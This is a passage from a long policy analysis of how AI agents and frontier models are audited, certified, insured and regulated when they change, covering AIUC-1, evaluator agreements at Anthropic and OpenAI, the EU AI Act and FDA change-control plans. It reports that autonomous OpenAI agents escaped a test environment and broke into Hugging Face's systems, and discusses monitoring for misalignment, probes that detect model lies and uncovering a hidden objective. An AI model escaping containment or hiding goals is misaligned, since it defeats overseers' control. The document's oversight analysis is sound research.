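The examples in E004 aren't exhaustive, and a cautious business could adopt the longer list. That list names "transaction authority" and "approval thresholds", which would clearly cover the $500 limit, whereas under E004 the retailer has to decide whether it counts as a workflow change. A retailer that wanted to avoid the paperwork could argue that it doesn't, because customers still request refunds in the same way.

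AIUC also told the Board that, after a material change, the institution should work out which risks, controls, tests and approvals the change affects. It could then reassess only those if it can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the refund limit changed, the retailer might retest payment decisions above $50 and its defences against fraud without repeating its tests for offensive language. The effects of a new model are harder to isolate because the model produces everything the agent writes, so the retailer would probably need to repeat most of its tests.

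The proposal is strictest about changes that take the system outside its operating envelope. In that case, the institution should revisit its decision to deploy "before expanded use". Under this rule, the retailer would have to reopen its approval before the agent paid its first unapproved refund over $50. As with outside consent, the review would come before the expanded use, but the institution would still make the decision.

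For high-risk uses, AIUC wants staff who did not build or operate the system to review it. It recommends considering an outside assessor when the institution lacks expertise or independence, or when the agent has substantial autonomy or authority. E004 includes neither provision, so the finance director's signature would be enough. If the retailer considered its refund agent high-risk, the proposal would have someone with no stake in the $200,000 saving review the 300 replayed claims.

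AIUC also suggests recording a status for each system, such as "conditionally approved", "suspended" or "due for reassessment". An insurer would learn more from this status than from a registry entry with a year-old date, but the status would be correct only if the institution reported its own changes.

### Changes under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and HITRUST

Other standards also have rules on changes, though none was written for a refund limit.

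| | What it covers | Outside checks | Rule on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent or product | Yearly audit, tests every three months | Business lists, approves and records changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yearly surveillance audits, new audit every three years | Organisation plans and controls changes; tells the certifier about major ones |
| SOC 2 (Type 2) | A service company's controls | Auditor's report on a past period | Company authorises, tests and approves changes |
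| HITRUST (two-year) | Information security controls | Interim assessment after one year | Certificate is conditional on no significant change that undermines compliance |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which cover an organisation's policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. startiso's online course *Maintaining Compliance* describes the three-year certification cycle. India's accreditation board, NABCB, examines certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires a legally enforceable contract between certifier and client and gives the certifier authority to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems, requires the client to tell the certifier promptly about matters such as major changes to the management system.

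This is a notice requirement, which the published AIUC-1 requirements lack, but it applies to a different kind of change. Merging two risk committees could require notice, but raising the refund limit through the usual approval process probably would not, because the process would not have changed.

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's conclusions about a service company's controls. To check change management, the auditor typically picks a sample of changes from the period and looks for evidence that somebody tested and approved each one. An AIUC-1 auditor checks E004 in much the same way. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told VentureBeat that SOC 2 covers cybersecurity in detail but does not address AI issues such as invented answers and tool calls. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that an employee approved new refund instructions without checking how they affected refunds.

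HITRUST certification is common in American healthcare, and whether it stays valid depends on what the organisation changes. But the organisation usually judges for itself whether a change is significant, at least until the interim assessment.

AIUC could adopt a fuller notice rule, like the one AACI uses for the healthcare organisations it certifies. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* explains that these organisations must notify AACI of changes that affect the certificate's scope or validity. AACI then reviews the nature and impact of each change. A similar rule at AIUC could cover changes to an agent's model or payment limits. AIUC would have to handle far more notices than a hospital certifier does, because a business can change an agent every week.

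### The certifier's interests

AIUC, which wrote the standard and accredits the auditors, also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser reports that security researcher Zack Korman argues this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with the credit rating business, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier usually answers to a separate accreditation body.

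AIUC also helps applicants prepare. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff help the applicant find and fill gaps in its evidence, including by updating policies, and then run the technical tests before the full audit. In Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor does more of the early work, but it still sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. If AIUC had helped the retailer write its list of changes that need approval, it would have little reason to object later that the refund limit was missing.

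The applicant also has influence. Zeltser notes that it chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, and that auditors compete for repeat business. He adds that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that partnering with Schellman would make certification "faster and more efficient". That may only mean that the two firms avoid duplicating work, but the applicant still has a commercial reason to prefer a quick audit.

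AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. In Fortune (2025), Kvist cites as precedents Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances and grew out of the insurance industry, and the crash-test standards that car insurers developed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours insurers over auditors that developers choose, because an insurer puts its own capital behind its assessment.

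This argument is strongest if the certifier pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer, which would pay the claims, and names Beazley as one partner. AIUC would earn commission, possibly with an extra payment if losses are low. Suppose it arranged 100 policies at $62,500 each, for $6.25 million in premiums, and earned an invented 15% regardless of losses plus an invented 5% if losses were low. If claims reached $10 million, the insurer would pay them, and AIUC would lose the extra $312,500 but keep its $937,500 basic commission. It might also lose the insurer's business, which could be a much stronger reason to be careful.

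The insurer that pays the claims therefore has the most to gain from strict change rules. It could refuse to back the policies unless AIUC required early retests after model changes or notice of higher payment limits. Neither the published standard nor the ElevenLabs announcement mentions such a condition.

AIUC sells certificates, so it has a reason to keep the rules light: customers may avoid a certificate that slows down every update. That could explain why code signing is optional and why customers approve their own changes, but the difficulty of reviewing frequent changes could also explain both. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for separate boards to oversee auditing standards. A board that sold neither certificates nor insurance could make code signing compulsory without worrying about losing customers.

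## What outside auditors can demand from frontier developers

The retailer's insurer and certifier have contracts with the retailer but not with the company that trains the model. When that company updates the model, it changes the refund agent and every other product that runs on the model.

Checking an update once, at the developer, would also take far fewer test runs than checking it at every deployer. If 500 deployers each made the 2,280 test runs needed to detect a doubling of a 2% failure rate, the total would be 1.14 million runs for a single update. An auditor at the developer could find a general decline with a tiny fraction of those runs, although each deployer would still need to test the model with its own instructions and tools.

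### A proposal to audit whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the developers themselves. As they define it, an outside party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The co-authors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and Trout and Dattani of AIUC. Several of the co-authors' employers could expect more work if developers adopted the proposal. Not all of the co-authors endorse every claim.

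The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users or their property; theft of models or user data; and wider social harms, such as addiction to AI. The refund agent's wrong payments would count as unintended behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. This is meant to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Anthropic disclosed a gap in August 2026 that an auditor could easily have missed in this way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company failed for eleven months to run 133 million contractor chats through filters meant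 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor who tested only the filters might have found that they worked well. To find the gap, the auditor would also have had to check which conversations passed through them.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
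|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly something about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | More about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
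| AAL-4 | Deepest checks | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Audits at higher levels need more access. Depending on the audit, the developer might have to give auditors access to the model's internals and training process, the company's records on computing power and governance, and its staff. To protect trade secrets, the developer could show the most sensitive material on site to a few auditors who have signed a strict non-disclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

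The proposal treats changes between audits more seriously than AIUC-1 does. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software. They propose that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would periodically study slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. They would also review the system after a major change, such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor the model's behaviour between reviews.

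A deployer could then learn that an assurance had lapsed, which it could not learn from a year-old certificate. But this only gives the deployer notice, because a lapsed finding doesn't take the new model offline. Somebody also has to decide which changes are major. OpenAI expected users to barely notice its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a review that depended on OpenAI's own judgement might never have started.

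### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, already does some of this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

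In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), judged whether the section's argument held up. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft.

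Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and only an outsider with access to the internal version could correct that impression.

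A conclusion that relies on a model's limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor would state that assumption, and the finding would lapse when the assumption no longer held. The actual report covered the period to 15 July, and the review appeared on 20 October, 97 days later. In that time, Anthropic could have given a customer its 60 days' notice of a model's retirement and then retired the model.

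METR had no power to hold up a model or an update. It was reviewing a finished report on models that already existed, and the only veto in the terms METR disclosed was one Anthropic held over the review. A right to block public releases would not have covered every model in the report, because Anthropic had no plans to release one of them, an internal-use model it calls Model 2.

METR can still change what a developer publishes. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating AI research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its review to reflect them and promised another update if the final wording affected its opinion. The review improved the written argument, but it didn't make the use of any model depend on the argument's quality.

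### What deeper access adds

METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the August report, on automated AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two METR reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't establish how much of this finding came from the extra access.

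Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access more directly. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and tested many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size to see which performed equally well. Where a probe with little access and many queries performs as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade access for queries or the reverse.

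Goyal and colleagues used small models for their simulations on fairness and swapped answers, but they also tested how well an auditor could detect lies by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The auditor used a probe to classify each reply as a lie or not, first with access to the text alone, then to the word probabilities, and then to the model's hidden layers, the internal stages between input and output. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. More queries and a larger probe helped modestly.

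If this holds for frontier models, a developer could give an auditor the readings from a single layer and keep the rest of the model secret, which might settle some disputes over trade secrets. But the probe was trained on particular types of lie. On unfamiliar types, deeper access didn't always help, though a larger probe still did. Other methods might also do better with the same resources, so the experiments give only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The results also apply only if the auditor has the model that customers use, which might require hardware attestation to confirm.

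Some audits need much more than query access. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which one team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A rule giving every auditor the same access would probably allow too much for some tasks and too little for others.

### The dispute over publication

Outsiders benefit from this access only if the auditor can tell them what it found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's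 position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having their staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

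Anthropic told Reuters that its past evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval of the full text of reports, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

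An earlier investigation suggests that evaluators may hold back even without a formal veto. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with a concern that it could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

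Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more generous arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover. The arrangement probably moves METR's work from AAL-1 towards AAL-2.

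Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An outside opinion would be especially useful on this subject, because it is the one on which Anthropic had to disclose its missing filters.

Even when an auditor has a good right to publish, readers can be left with little evidence to check. The November review of automated research accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish,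 who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what speeds up Anthropic's research would speed up other developers too, increasing the risk that METR is worried about. That is a serious argument, but the redactions mean that an insurer has to trust METR's judgement, much as the retailer's customers have to trust its auditor's.

### OpenAI's release gates

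Developers also have internal checks that a model must pass. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

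OpenAI added to these checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which set out the evidence and reasoning for believing a model is safe. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

A safety case is a much fuller record than the retailer's file on its refund limit, and the first review happens before even OpenAI's own staff can use the model. But both document an approval, and like the finance director who approved the $500 limit, OpenAI's leaders are responsible for a business that gains from going ahead.

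Outsiders can now see part of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training, and will receive safety case documents. OpenAI and Transluce plan to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. This would help an auditor judge OpenAI's release process, but Transluce has no vote in the decisions.

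Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims. One is that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

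Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor could therefore find a weakness in the tests and still not know whether managers had skipped a required review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the November terms a retreat from that pledge. OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and Mowshowitz warns that the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

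### What an auditor can do about a refusal

The agreements differ most in what the evaluator may say:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see, with three exclusions | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
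| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

An evaluator inside the company can learn about a change while the model is still in training, earlier than any insurer or certifier learns of the retailer's changes. Yet none of these agreements requires the evaluator's consent to the change. The developer chose the evaluators, negotiated the scope and decided what to exclude. Future funding is also uncertain. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges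 that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled system for paying them.

If a developer refuses to cooperate, the evaluator's main remedy is to say so publicly. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An evaluator can also withdraw, but it would lose its access and the developer would still have its model. Reports that compare several companies may be harder for any one of them to control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company had the right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR did not design the pilot for robust accountability.

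Publicity works only if somebody the developer needs, such as a customer or investor, reacts to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments set strict audit requirements when they buy AI systems for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require explicit AI insurance from frontier developers that bid for public contracts. The insurer could then ask for the unredacted audit before cover started. A developer that doesn't need the contract can still refuse outside evaluation unless a law requires it, as some bills would.

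## Where law requires or backs a check on changes

A state can forbid a change until an outsider approves it, whether or not the business has signed a contract. Few laws do this for AI systems, and the main European one would not cover the refund agent.

### The EU's consent rule

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, even if another company trained the model. If the refund agent were high-risk, the retailer would be its provider. Before launch, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For some systems, a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by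 a national authority, carries out the assessment and issues a certificate.

Under point 4.7 of Annex VII (European Commission, *Annex VII*), the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change to a certified system that could affect its compliance or intended purpose. The body assesses the change and decides whether it requires a new conformity assessment. If it doesn't, and the body approves the change, the body issues a supplement to the certificate.

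Point 4.7 requires outside consent, which is stronger than anything in AIUC-1 or the published insurance terms. Under AIUC-1's rule on approvals, the business decides which changes are serious. Under point 4.7, the provider still has to recognise that a change could matter, but the notified body then decides how much it matters. The duty also covers unplanned changes that the provider discovers. If a developer redirected a model name to a different model, the provider would have to report it on finding out, by which time the change would be live.

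The text sets no deadline for the notified body's answer and doesn't expressly tell the provider to keep the old version running in the meantime. The references to "intended changes" and to approval suggest that the provider must get approval first, and a provider that went ahead without it would be running a system its certificate doesn't describe. The text also makes no exception for forced changes, such as a model's retirement.

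The notified body can demand much more evidence than an insurer usually gets. It can require further tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. An assessor could therefore reject a 200-run comparison. Where relevant to its task, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. As a last resort, after a reasoned request, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. A business that rents a frontier model over the internet doesn't have the parameters, so the notified body would need the developer's cooperation to get them.

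A provider that skips a required assessment risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities, unlike insurers, can also order a system off the market.

### Which systems need a notified body

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that only systems in the first area, biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body. Providers in the other seven assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control.

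Even in biometrics, the requirement may come to cover fewer systems. A provider must use a notified body if there are no harmonised standards (official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements) and the Commission has not issued common specifications in their place. Once standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can choose internal control instead, so publishing good standards could reduce the number of systems whose changes need an outsider's consent. But the Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas if it finds that internal control doesn't work well and that enough assessors are available.

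Medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety laws follow a different route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the parts of Annex VII that apply to them, including point 3.4 but not point 4.7. Changes to the product fall under the product's own law, which for medical devices includes rules on approval by a notified body. Under point 3.4, a provider must report any intended change to its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI systems, and the notified body decides whether a reassessment is necessary. A hospital software company could therefore need outside review of a change to its testing procedure under one law and of a model update under another.

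The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a business therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements before it changes a biometric system.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once somebody significantly changes its design, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives outsiders a check when the system changes, but it also gives the provider a reason to leave an ageing system alone or to describe a large change as a small one.

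In the EU, a provider ordinarily chooses the notified body that assesses its high-risk system. But where the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the AI Office will be responsible for any required third-party assessment, with some exceptions. The AI Office will delegate the work to notified bodies, which will act on the Commission's behalf, and can withdraw the delegation if they do the work badly. The provider will still pay for the assessment.

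### When a modification makes a new system

Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if the only user of the modified system is the business already running it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed.

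Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that requires a new assessment. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider planned those changes and assessed them at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes EU guidance on product rules under which the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

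Schnurr's paper, for a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, works through the case of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr then takes smaller changes one at a time:

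| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for every vacancy | The function and data are the same, but it affects more people |
| It retrains the software on the past year's applications | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between demographic groups |
| It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings | No code or training data changes, but the risk may |
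| The vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model | Accuracy may change significantly; the answer may depend on what the first assessment anticipated |

Changing the cut-off is much like changing the refund limit, because an employee changes one number and the rest of the software stays the same. The vendor's new model is like the refund agent's forced upgrade. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on these questions when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He suggests conceptual criteria, a typology covering models, instructions, tools, safeguards and human oversight, and lists of changes that do and do not count.

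Later changes are compared with the first assessment, so a provider can gain by describing its system broadly from the start. If the original file covers model upgrades within certain limits, a later upgrade within them is not a substantial modification. A narrow description is quicker to assess, but more changes will then need a new assessment. For job-screening software, the provider writes the file, assesses it, and later judges whether a change falls outside it. The Act makes the retailer's private approval record a legal duty, and a regulator may ask to see it, but no outsider has to approve a change before it is made.

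The rule also applies to each system separately. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's software uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its software under a plan it declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. The alarm software now receives scores from a different distribution than the one its maker tested, so it may work worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification.

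### When the deployer takes on the provider's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business becomes legally responsible for somebody else's system if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer turned a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed none of the assistant's code.

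The original provider must then help. Since the Omnibus, its duties include supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It can be fined for refusing. Deployers normally struggle to get this kind of evidence from developers. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

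A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model or tool inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to get notice of model updates and the results of the supplier's own tests, though the Act leaves the two companies to negotiate the details.

### The one-third-of-compute test

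The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, so the European Commission needed a rule for when a business that retrains a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the business doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

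Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose the retailer trained a model with a trillion parameters on 5,000 refund conversations of 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes), and went through them three times. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹² × (5,000 × 1,000 × 3) = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 37,000 times as much. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how far a model's behaviour has changed. A retailer could cause emergent misalignment while staying far below the threshold.

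A business that crosses the threshold with an ordinary model becomes a new provider, but has to document only its own changes and the new training data. A business that crosses it with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that category, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The law firm Orrick's commentary *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify which party must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies, so perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

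The test doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the developer, before or after release, belongs to the life of the same model. A developer could therefore retrain its model heavily without legally creating a new one. It must still keep its documentation up to date for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. The retailer could expect revised documentation after an update, but it would have no right to reject the update.

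Developers of systemic-risk models have a further duty to assess and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to update their risk report if the case for considering a model acceptably safe has materially weakened. If a deliberate change to the model weakened the case, they must finish the update before releasing the change. The AI Office receives the updated report, so the regulator gets evidence about the change without any business having to negotiate for it. The AI Office does not have to approve the change before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach their duties, and it can restrict a model's availability.

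### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law has a way of handling frequent updates that the AI Act uses only in outline. Under the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a set of future changes at the same time as the device. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled device software describes three parts, which the manufacturer writes and submits with its application to sell the device:

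1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining an image-reading model on scans from a new type of machine.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects in combination.

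The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. After that, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol, passes the tests and records the results. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Significant changes that aren't in the plan, and generally changes to the plan itself, go through the usual process, which may require a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA may treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

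An assessment of combined changes might have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

An insurer could copy this arrangement for the refund agent. The plan might allow the retailer to move to a newer model from the same developer if it makes no more than 75 wrong decisions in 3,000 fresh test cases. That result would rule out, with about 95% confidence, a failure rate above 3%. The plan would keep the $50 limit and require employees to take over if no replacement passed. Once the insurer had accepted the plan, the retailer could replace a model retired with 60 days' notice without waiting for a new review by the insurer. Raising the limit to $500 would fall outside the plan and need separate consent.

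The drawback is that the outsider approves the method but not the result. Unless the plan requires a report, the new model could go live without anyone outside the company looking at the 3,000 cases, and a manufacturer could misapply its own protocol. The approach is also better suited to devices with a narrow purpose and a measurable outcome, such as spotting fractures, where a company can set a pass mark. A company would have trouble listing in advance what a general-purpose model might do differently after its next round of training.

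### Published reports in California and New York

American states have concentrated on the companies that train frontier models. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Every report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved.

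Large developers decide what "substantially modified" means and must explain how they decide in a published safety framework. The phrase has little in common with the EU's definition. A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, but large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

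SB 53 gives some legal force to developers' promises. A large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it breaks its own published framework, fails to publish a required report, or makes certain false statements about its risks. If its framework commits it to outside testing before it releases a substantially modified model, skipping the test violates the law. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company above the revenue threshold. The law also lets developers write vaguer commitments, which leave less to enforce.

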